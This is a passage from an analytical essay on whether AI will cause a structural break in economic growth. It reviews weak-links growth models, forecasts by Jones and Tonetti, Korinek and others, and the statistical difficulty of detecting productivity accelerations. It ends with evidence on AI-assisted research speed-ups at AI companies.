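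The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, the lost share of growth is at least 57 per cent. With 0.5 it is 134 per cent, so TFP would have fallen. An elasticity of 0.5 also implies that baseline growth was at most −0.9 per cent a year for 73 years. It is hard to believe that people, or the economy in general, got that much worse at everything except automation, so either 0.5 is too high or Deep Research's estimate of the pace of automation is.

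Jones and Tonetti's estimates have varied. Their January 2026 draft put the machines' lead at 5 points or more in every sector, on a slightly different definition, while the March version puts it at 3. The summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. The evidence probably supports calling automation a major source of growth, but not attributing 87 per cent of growth to it.

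### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between automation and research to the model and consider two cases. In one, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points and firms automated about 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

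| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Explosion | None this century | Around 2060, if machines can do every task |

If past patterns continue, growth rises very slowly, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent a year. Automation accounts for only part of the rise. Jones and Tonetti also assume that other productivity, which they estimate has been falling by 0.6 per cent a year, gradually stops falling.

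Jones and Tonetti also model three possibilities for the hardest tasks: machines take over all of them by some date, leave an ever smaller fraction to people, or never manage the last 3 per cent. If past patterns continue, growth is almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years. Much later, growth explodes under full automation, but slows to 0.5 per cent a year if people must always do some of the tasks. That is the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work. Their examples of tasks that people may still have to do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building.

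The slow result is more fragile than these long horizons suggest. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ, and growth explodes if it is above one. For the computer industry it is 2.06. For private business it is 0.95, so close to one that a small change in the inputs could push it over the threshold. They also offer a shortcut:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth in output.

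With their inputs for private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or just under 1. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ to (0.5 + 1.7/0.5) / 3, or 1.3, and growth eventually explodes even if automation continues at its past pace. The explosion could still be a long way off, because it takes until about 2060 even when Φ is 2.06.

In the fast case, weak links delay an explosion by decades, but growth is still faster than normal in the meantime. The case is already out of date as a literal forecast, because it starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, much faster than the American economy has been growing. It is better read as an estimate of how long an explosion would take after machines everywhere started improving as fast as computers did.

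### Growth by 2030

The three scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues use a similar model with an elasticity of 0.5.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
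| Wages in all other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Even in the substantial scenario, growth is faster than the 4.7 per cent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity wherever people use it. Wages rise by a third in jobs such as construction and nursing assistance, because these jobs are the weak links and the rest of the economy needs more of them. Nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed because they can't change occupation fast enough.

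The extreme scenario also shows how much it matters that the weak-links formula holds inputs fixed. The tasks that AI performs in this scenario account for about 18 per cent of GDP. If AI made their output unlimited and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by 22 per cent. In the scenario, GDP rises by 32 per cent, even though the output of these tasks is far from unlimited, because firms increase the capital stock by 56 per cent and some workers move to other jobs. If capital responded much more slowly, GDP would rise by 21 per cent.

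One year of 15.4 per cent growth, while AI use is rising fastest along its S-curve, is not a structural break. AI in this model can do only cognitive work, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots. They also leave out much of the feedback from research, so their model cannot produce explosive growth.

In one survey, 10,980 American adults estimated what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets anyone enter their own answers and see the result. With the survey answers as inputs, the model gives median growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public directly about GDP growth, their median forecast for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4 per cent. The surveys differ in their samples and the periods they cover,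 but the gap suggests that people who expect a lot from AI do not expect it to raise GDP much, or that the model overestimates how much AI's capabilities will raise output.

### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 per cent

Moll and Imas wrote their September 2026 essay in response to much higher growth forecasts from people in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, has advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year. They expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags", and their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent applies only to the next 10 to 15 years. They point out that Anthropic's own model forecasts double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

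Their baseline forecast is still large. After 15 years of annual growth at 4 to 5 per cent, GDP would be 34 to 54 per cent higher than after 15 years at 2 per cent. The 54 per cent is about the gain that the weak-links formula gives for unlimited cognitive work, with an elasticity of 0.5 and all other inputs fixed.

Growth of 10 per cent for 15 years would make GDP about three times as high as growth of 2 per cent would. In the calculation with unlimited cognitive work, GDP reaches between 2.7 and 4 times its starting level after workers have moved and capital has grown. Weak links alone therefore do not rule out double-digit growth. Moll and Imas have a stronger case on timing, because within 15 years AI would have to become able to do nearly unlimited cognitive work and the economy would have to reorganise around it.

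### New tasks and the choice of elasticity

Jones and Tonetti's list includes only tasks that already existed in 1950, so it leaves out jobs such as repairing computers. They reply that most new work is a new way of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. If every task is essential, a longer list might also lower output, because each new task could be another weak link. Jones and Tonetti tried a version of their model in which new goods bring new tasks, and report that many of its predictions were the same.

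This is a reasonable defence of the model but a weaker defence of the 87 per cent figure. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new human tasks appeared roughly as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, and about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. If those new tasks belong on the list, people were concentrating on fewer tasks at half the measured rate or less. At half the measured rate, Jones and Tonetti's method can no longer show that automation contributed much to growth.

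The evidence on the elasticity is indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital in general. One review of these studies favours 0.3, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these numbers are upper limits for substitution between tasks, because firms that replace workers with capital can also automate more tasks, which raises the measured elasticity. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates based on occupations range from below one to above one. If the elasticity were one or more, no task would be essential, and unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. An elasticity that high seems very unlikely for the whole economy, since half a century of very rapid progress in computing has not come close to making output unlimited.

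Elasticities between 0.3 and 0.75 are harder to rule out. With a share of one-third, they give anything from a 19 per cent gain to a more than threefold rise. The studies also measure responses to fairly small changes in costs. If AI made some tasks almost free, companies would have a strong reason to redesign their products so that they need fewer of the expensive human tasks, as online banks manage without tellers. The elasticity could then be higher than in the past.

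### Would general AI remove the weak links sooner?

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because he thinks automation will come much earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. He compares this with 13 per cent in their fast scenario, but that figure comes from a different version of their paper. The figure in the March version is 9.6 per cent.

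In the past, each machine removed only a few bottlenecks, and engineers had to start again on the next ones, because a machine built for one job, such as harvesting grain, could not do a very different one, such as typing letters. A sufficiently general AI could learn many different jobs, including whichever ones had become bottlenecks. Past automation rates, even those of the computer industry, would then be a poor guide to future ones.

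In the extreme scenario for 2030, machines take over nearly 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year, about twice the rate in the computer industry and five times the rate in private business since 1950. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses a different model, in which growth may exceed 20 per cent once AI does 30 per cent of useful tasks, but explosive growth requires AI to do about 50 to 70 per cent. In both models, growth can rise far above 2 per cent while many weak links remain, if automation is fast enough.

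In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the divide mainly to the importance economists give to weak links. Disagreement over how fast AI will automate tasks seems at least as important. Jones and Tonetti themselves get explosive growth when automation is fast enough, and McCluskey's growth forecast would be far too high if AI automated human tasks only as fast as earlier machines did.

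One reply to McCluskey is that learning a job is only part of automating it. Firms also need robots for physical work, permission to use them and customers who accept them. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks and regulation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. But they were asking whether explosive growth is possible at all, whereas McCluskey's forecast requires AI to do nearly all cognitive work, and companies to build enough robots to do much of the rest, within about 14 years.

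## Could the growth statistics reveal a break, and how soon?

A jump in growth to 30 per cent a year would be obvious without a statistical test. Many economists' forecasts imply that AI will add about 1 percentage point or less to annual growth. A rise of that size could take a decade or more to confirm, because growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology. Even then, the overall growth rate would not show whether AI caused the rise.

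### How long a change takes to stand out

Suppose yearly growth varies at random around a known average, with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the average of *n* years varies less, with a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, known as its standard error. By convention, a difference stands out when it is twice its standard error. A change of *d* points in the true growth rate reaches that size when *d* = 2*s*/√*n*, so the number of years needed is

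*n* = (2*s*/*d*)².

The table shows the result for three values of *s*. The lowest, 1, is about the standard deviation, in percentage points, of yearly growth in output per hour in the 2010s. The highest, 2.6, is the typical yearly shock to total GDP in the series that Papell and Prodan simulated, excluding the Depression and the war. The middle value, 1.5, is a compromise, since the 2010s had no recession and were unusually calm.

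| Change in growth rate | *s* = 1.0 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 years | 36 years | 108 years |
| 1 point | 4 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 3 points | under 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |

These times are optimistic, because with exactly *n* years of data a real change has only an even chance of passing the test. Luck can make the measured change smaller than the true one. Getting an 80 per cent chance takes twice as long, so a one-point rise when *s* is 1.5 would take 18 years to detect instead of nine. If economists also have to search for the date of the change, they need a difference of about three standard errors, which increases the nine years to 20.

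The formula also assumes that economists know the old average exactly. If they estimate it from *m* earlier years, the equation becomes 1/*n* = (*d*/2*s*)² − 1/*m*. With 12 earlier years and an *s* of 1.5, confirming a one-point rise takes 36 years. They could never confirm a half-point rise, because the old average is too uncertain. A longer baseline would help, but growth in output per hour has moved in long waves, so the choice of baseline affects the answer.

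Quarterly figures would not reveal a break much sooner than yearly ones. They provide four times as many observations, but annualized quarterly growth is about twice as variable as yearly growth, so the two effects roughly cancel.

### Revisions, recessions and investment booms

The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raised its estimate of growth in output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6 to 4.9 per cent, mainly because the bureau had revised its estimate of output upward. The estimate for the full year rose from 2.1 per cent, in the bureau's earlier notice *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4 per cent.

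Earlier in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average growth in output per hour since the end of 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. Growth in the previous business cycle was 1.5 per cent, so the apparent acceleration rose from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

In February 2026, a similar revision cut the estimate of jobs added in the United States in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The revision persuaded Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, that AI's effect had become visible, but Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, still saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation (Fortune, 2026).

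Recessions distort measured productivity in both directions. Output per hour falls if firms keep staff who have little to do, and rises if they dismiss people in the least productive jobs, even though nobody has become more productive. Syverson, in his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, thinks the large rise and fall in American productivity during the pandemic was mostly this kind of distortion.

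In its *Total Factor Productivity* (TFP) series, the San Francisco Fed tries to remove the effect of utilisation, which is how hard firms use their workers and machines. Nobody measures workers' effort directly, so the Fed infers it mainly from changes in hours per worker. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, TFP grew by 1.1 per cent, but estimated utilisation rose by 1.5 per cent, so adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 per cent. American technology is unlikely to have got worse that year. The adjusted series is noisy, and its quarterly growth went from an annual rate of 2.35 per cent to −2.19 per cent within the same four quarters.

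An investment boom can raise growth without any improvement in technology. If capital per hour of work grows 3 percentage points faster than usual and capital earns a third of income, labour productivity grows 1 percentage point faster. The extra growth ends when capital per hour returns to its usual growth rate, so the boom raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. For this reason, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026), in the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, considers the recent recovery in productivity growth unlikely to be very persistent.

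Building data centres also adds directly to GDP, though less than the spending suggests, because many of the computers are imports and GDP counts only domestic production. In a Federal Reserve Board note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the net effect varied a lot between quarters, depending on imports. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so their estimate is approximate and relies on categories that include other software and equipment.

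### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve, a term from Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson, can also hide a new technology's effect at first. It arises because standard accounts include the cost of reorganising a firm but not the result.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. Some of them leave production for a few years to redesign the firm. The redesign makes each worker 3 per cent more productive in the fifth year and 6 per cent more productive in the sixth.

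| Year | Workers on the redesign | Measured output | Measured growth | Growth if the redesign counted as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 2 | 98 | −2.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | −2.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 96 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 100.9 | +5.1% | +3.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 106 | +5.0% | +2.9% |

Measured growth is wrong only when the amount of hidden investment changes. In the fourth year it is correct, although measured output is still 4 per cent too low. TFP has a further error later on, because the new design is a kind of capital that statisticians don't record, so they attribute the output it produces to TFP.

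The three economists estimate that this understatement can last well over a decade for some technologies and add up to more than 10 per cent of productivity. Syverson concludes that AI could be having an effect even if measured growth stayed slow. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any run of poor figures could be the dip before a rise.

For the J-curve to hide 1 point of growth a year for ten years, hidden investment would have to rise by about 10 per cent of output, or $9,000 a year for every American at today's income. The J-curve could therefore hide a one-point rise in growth if hidden investment were extremely large, but it couldn't hide growth of 10 per cent a year for long. So far, American productivity growth has not dipped as AI has spread.

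### How long it took to recognise the 1990s boom

The computer boom of 1995 to 2004 illustrates these problems. In her speech *The AI Moment?* (2026), San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly recalls that businesses were investing heavily in computers in the mid-1990s while official figures showed little effect on productivity. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted those figures. He argued in September 1996 that more detailed data showed productivity growth picking up, and that this was helping to contain inflation even as wages rose. Later revisions showed that productivity had begun to accelerate before 1995.

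Most economists took longer to be convinced. Greenspan told Congress in 1999 that information technology had raised productivity growth, and influential growth-accounting studies followed in 2000, so recognition took four or five years. Growth had risen by roughly 1.5 points, and the formula gives a similar delay of four years to detect a rise of that size when *s* is 1.5.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, tests how clearly the data would have shown the late-1990s boom while it was happening. Their statistical model assumes that the economy switches between periods of high and low average growth, and calculates the probability of being in each. With data up to 2025, the late 1990s clearly belong to a high-growth period. With data only up to 1997, the probability of high growth was rising, but the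 result was much less clear, and estimates based on labour productivity were more optimistic than those based on TFP. People at the time had even less information, because the data had not yet been revised.

Economists took even longer to notice the end of the boom. Growth slowed around 2004, but in 2007 Stephen Oliner, Daniel Sichel and Kevin Stiroh still estimated that output per hour would grow by about 2.25 per cent a year. It grew by only 1.5 per cent a year from then until 2019. The 2008 recession hid the change. It gave people another explanation for weak growth, and then output per hour rose quickly as firms cut jobs. In a 2015 paper, John Fernald showed that the slowdown had started before the recession. Musalem recalls a similar mistake in the 1970s, when the Federal Reserve overestimated productivity growth and allowed inflation to take hold.

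In 2004, the data would have given strong evidence that growth had risen since 1995, but no sign that the boom was ending. Likewise, even nine years of fast growth from AI would not be enough to distinguish a structural break from a temporary boom.

### Growth since 2023

In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) compares recent growth in American business with two earlier periods. The figures are annual averages in per cent.

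| | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP, after adjusting for utilisation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Output per hour has grown 1 percentage point faster since 2023 than in the previous period, but TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of the difference. Most of the rest came from investment and from firms using their workers and machines more intensively. TFP growth is also far below its pace during the computer boom.

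Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, according to the December 2026 release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is 0.8 percentage points faster than from 2007 to 2019, but only slightly above the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

Even the recovery falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, about two standard errors. The difference of 0.8 points between a period of nearly seven years and one of 12 is 1.7 standard errors if *s* is 1, and 1.1 if *s* is 1.5.

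The latest quarter's 4.9 per cent was the fastest growth since 2020, but we can infer little from it alone, since the other three quarters of the past year averaged only about 1.6 per cent. The year-on-year rate has also varied. Fleming's *Q1 2026* reported 2.9 per cent for the year to the first quarter of 2026, half a point more than the latest year-on-year rate.

Models that switch between high and low growth give mixed results too. In the San Francisco Fed model, the chance that the economy was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 was 57 per cent using labour productivity, but only 21 per cent using TFP. Staff at the St. Louis Fed used a different model and got 25 per cent for early 2026, according to Musalem. The answers are so uncertain because a few years of growth are weak evidence of the average rate. If that rate is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3 per cent, and *s* is 1.5, three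 years of growth at 2.5 per cent raise the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 62 per cent. And since the models' estimates of high growth come from past booms, a high probability would be evidence of another boom rather than a structural break.

The timing suggests that AI did not start the recovery. Syverson finds that output per hour has grown about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, but ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year, and investment in AI was still small. Americans were also starting more businesses and changing jobs more often as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the rise in productivity growth mostly predates current AI and that AI's effect on the overall figure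 appears small so far. They still think large, lasting effects are likely in the future.

Nobody has worked out exactly what share of the rise predates AI. But firms' use of AI has grown a great deal since 2023. If AI were the main cause of the rise and nothing else had changed, productivity growth should have clearly risen over that period too, and it has not. The estimates of AI use above imply that AI added only 0.1 to 0.15 points a year to TFP growth between 2024 and mid-2026. Even with an *s* of 1, a contribution of 0.15 points would take nearly 180 years to stand out in the total.

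### Why total growth cannot show what AI did

More years of data reduce the noise, but they can't separate two explanations that predict the same growth rate. If growth stays at 2 per cent, AI may have added nothing, or it may have offset the declining contribution of an older technology. The same problem arose in Carlaw and Lipsey's simulations, where the arrival of a technology often produced no recognisable change in total output.

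The recovery since 2022 raises this question on a small scale. AI may have contributed almost nothing, or its contribution may have grown while the post-pandemic boost from new businesses and job changes faded.

Comparing industries can help distinguish the two explanations, even when both fit the same total growth rate. If AI is replacing a fading source of growth, industries that use it heavily should speed up relative to their own past while the others slow down. This gap should not appear if AI has no effect on growth.

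In *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, a Dallas Fed article, Davis finds something close to the first pattern. Since early 2024, output per hour has grown by 3.7 per cent a year in information, finance and professional services, the industries most exposed to AI, and by 1.7 per cent elsewhere. The three industries account for 16 per cent of hours worked but 40 per cent of productivity growth. Productivity growth elsewhere has been declining since it peaked in 2023. But productivity in the three industries might have grown faster than in the rest of the economy even without AI.

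Studies that allow for past growth find weaker evidence. Soto and colleagues also find faster growth in the exposed industries, but the trends for industries with high, medium and low exposure have stayed fairly consistent. Li finds that the industries with the highest AI use generally do not contribute more to growth than they did before the pandemic, with professional services the main exception. In a Kansas City Fed study by Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller, differences in AI use account for 19 per cent of the variation in industries' recent productivity growth, but only 3 per cent of the variation in how much their contributions have risen since the 2010s.

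With so few industries, a single one can change the result. Syverson finds that industries with more AI use had a larger rise in their contributions, but the correlation is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It more than doubles when retail is excluded, because retail productivity accelerated even though few retailers used AI. Syverson acknowledges the risk of excluding an inconvenient industry after seeing the data.

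The gains may also come from making AI rather than using it. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. The sector includes software publishers and data-hosting companies, and the Kansas City Fed study traces much of its recent contribution to these businesses. Strong demand for cloud computing could raise their output per hour before their customers gained anything from AI.

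Growth statistics may omit some of the gains from AI. Statisticians often estimate the output of services by dividing revenue by a price index. If AI lets a law firm draft twice as many contracts at half the price, its revenue stays the same. The statistics will show that output doubled only if the index records the full fall in price.

Comparing firms avoids some differences between industries, but well-run firms may adopt AI earlier and grow faster even without it. Executives' own estimates may also be unreliable. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives of American firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The gains seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from lower costs. If firms using AI took some of that demand from competitors, the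 national gain would be smaller than the gain to those firms.

AI can do the same tasks in Germany as in the United States, but people use it to different degrees, so comparing countries helps separate the effect of AI from other features of the exposed industries. Davis measures how much people of working age use Claude, which is 3.7 times the world average in the United States and 1.9 times in the European Union. Exposed industries grew faster than others in the United States, but not in the European Union as a whole. Across individual countries, the link between exposure and growth was stronger where people used Claude more. This makes the American result harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of those industries. But the measure covers only one company's AI, and countries that use it heavily may have other advantages in the same industries. Davis describes the result as a correlation.

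Even a perfect comparison would measure only the difference between AI's effects on the two groups. If AI added 1.5 percentage points to growth in exposed industries and 0.5 points everywhere else, the comparison would show 1 point and miss the half-point that all industries shared. A general-purpose technology is especially likely to have shared effects, because its benefits spread to industries that barely use it.

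## What evidence would show a break before the growth figures do?

Before an economy starts to grow much faster, its spending, incomes and research should begin to change, and investors may anticipate the faster growth. Some of these signs could appear years before a rise in growth can be distinguished from normal fluctuations. All of them also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Nordhaus's tests

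William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) contains the best-known list of early signs. They are signs of a "singularity", which he defined in the paper's 2017 draft as growth above 20 per cent a year.

His model has two inputs. Labour grows slowly or not at all, while information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth in output per person declines. If it is above one, producers shift towards information capital. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100 per cent, and growth accelerates without limit because information capital helps produce more of itself. In one simulation, where capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years.

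The first six tests below come from the draft. The published version also looks at the price of capital goods and at wages, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above one) | Unclear, because the elasticity is close to one |
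| Productivity growth rises | No, TFP grew by only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio was falling slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity also speeds up outside information technology | No |
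| Capital goods become very cheap | Only slowly, apart from computers |
| Wage growth speeds up | No, it was slowing |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results and concluded that a singularity was about a century away or more.

Newer evidence has not made the results much more favourable. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies that estimate the elasticity at between 0.3 and 0.7. Growth in output per hour has only returned to about its postwar average, and outside the industries most exposed to AI it has been slowing since 2023. Carollo and colleagues document a surge in data-centre investment, which should raise information capital's share. But the surge has also pushed up the price of memory chips, and software has become more expensive too. If a singularity is near, capital goods should be getting cheaper.

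Nordhaus also checked whether consumers might speed up growth by shifting their spending toward fast-improving goods. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of budgets, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Failing these tests doesn't rule out a structural break. Nordhaus tested only for growth of 20 per cent that comes from replacing labour with information capital. AI could also raise growth by speeding up research, and a lasting rise from 2 to 3 per cent might not show up in most of his indicators.

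### Capital's share of income

Capital's share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and land instead of to workers. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when this share passes 80 per cent. He calculated that if the share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would pass 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years.

Jones and Tonetti put the share at 42 per cent of private business income in 2023. The simulations in Jones's May 2026 slides start at 38.2 per cent, probably because they cover more of the economy. From either starting point, the share would reach 80 per cent between about 2104 and 2115 at Nordhaus's pace, so the newer figures barely change his answer.

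A much smaller rise could still produce a structural break. In Nordhaus's model, with a constant workforce and a given capital share α, steady growth is

*g* = α*h* / (1 − α),

where *h* is the rate at which capital improves. If α is 40 per cent and *h* is 3 per cent, growth is 2 per cent. Raising α to 50 per cent raises growth to 3 per cent, and at Nordhaus's pace that would take only about 21 years.

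But capital's share has been rising since 2000, and productivity growth slowed for most of that time, so something other than a break probably caused much of the rise. Nordhaus counts all income other than pay as capital income, including depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. He notes that some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement errors. Weak links could also keep the share from rising during a break.

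Rising wages are no evidence against an approaching break, because wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Pay per worker equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so if the share drops from 60 to 45 per cent while output per worker doubles, pay rises by half. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that a competitive economy has a labour share at which wages are highest, and that this share depends only on capital per worker. As long as labour's actual share is above that level, further automation lowers the share and raises wages. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages are growing by 200 per cent a year by year 80, when workers receive only a very small share of total income.

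### The share paid to computers

In Nordhaus's model, computers take a growing share of income as a singularity approaches, but so far this has not happened. In the San Francisco talk, Jones said the share of GDP paid to computers rose from 2.5 to 3.1 per cent during the 1990s and then fell from about 3 to 2 per cent over the last 25 years.

Jones's slides from May 2026 use a different measure, information technology as a percentage of value added. The chart's axis runs from 3 to 4.5 per cent, so a series that had fallen to 2 per cent would not fit on it. Joining the two series would show a rise or fall that never happened. On both measures, falling prices have kept the share small.

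The share depends on price multiplied by quantity, so the same improvement in technology can raise or lower it. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to everything else. With an elasticity of one-half, buyers use 41 per cent more computing but spend 29 per cent less on it. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much and spend 41 per cent more.

The share has fallen very slowly given how fast computing has improved. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. If the elasticity were one-half and the uses of computers were fixed, that decline would cut the share by about 31 per cent a year. A fall from 3 to 2 per cent over 25 years is only 1.6 per cent a year. The comparison is rough, since businesses pay for more than raw computation, but it suggests that people found new uses for computers almost as fast as the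 price dropped.

Computers' share can rise because use is growing or because chips are scarce, and the price of computing helps distinguish the two. If the share rises while computing gets cheaper, buyers are increasing their use faster than the price is falling, as Nordhaus's model requires. If it rises because memory chips have become more expensive, the country may be paying more for the same amount of computing. The first pattern is more promising but can be temporary, since the rise in the 1990s reversed within a few years.

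### Research at AI companies

An early sign of a break could appear in AI companies' own research, since their staff can use new models before anyone else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well its agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on a computer) do the research tasks that staff give them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75 per cent of tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

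Success rates depend partly on which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn which tasks agents are good at, the rate goes up even if the agents haven't improved. The rate can also stay flat while the agents get much better, because researchers start giving them harder tasks.

OpenAI's earlier report, from September, shows more clearly how much people still had to do. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, although until June they had worked less than people. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments than before, but the company also had more computing power for them. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures of activity, because the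 work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

Improvement in the models themselves is a more useful measure than activity. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. If both estimates are right, the models would have improved 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI increased that pace by two-thirds.

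That would be a large effect, but the estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

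Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities.

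Both statements could be true. AI could contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress if other sources of improvement were fading, much as Jones suggests for the whole economy. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing more recent changes. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it relies on a measured index rather than a remark in an interview.

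### Ideas in the rest of the economy

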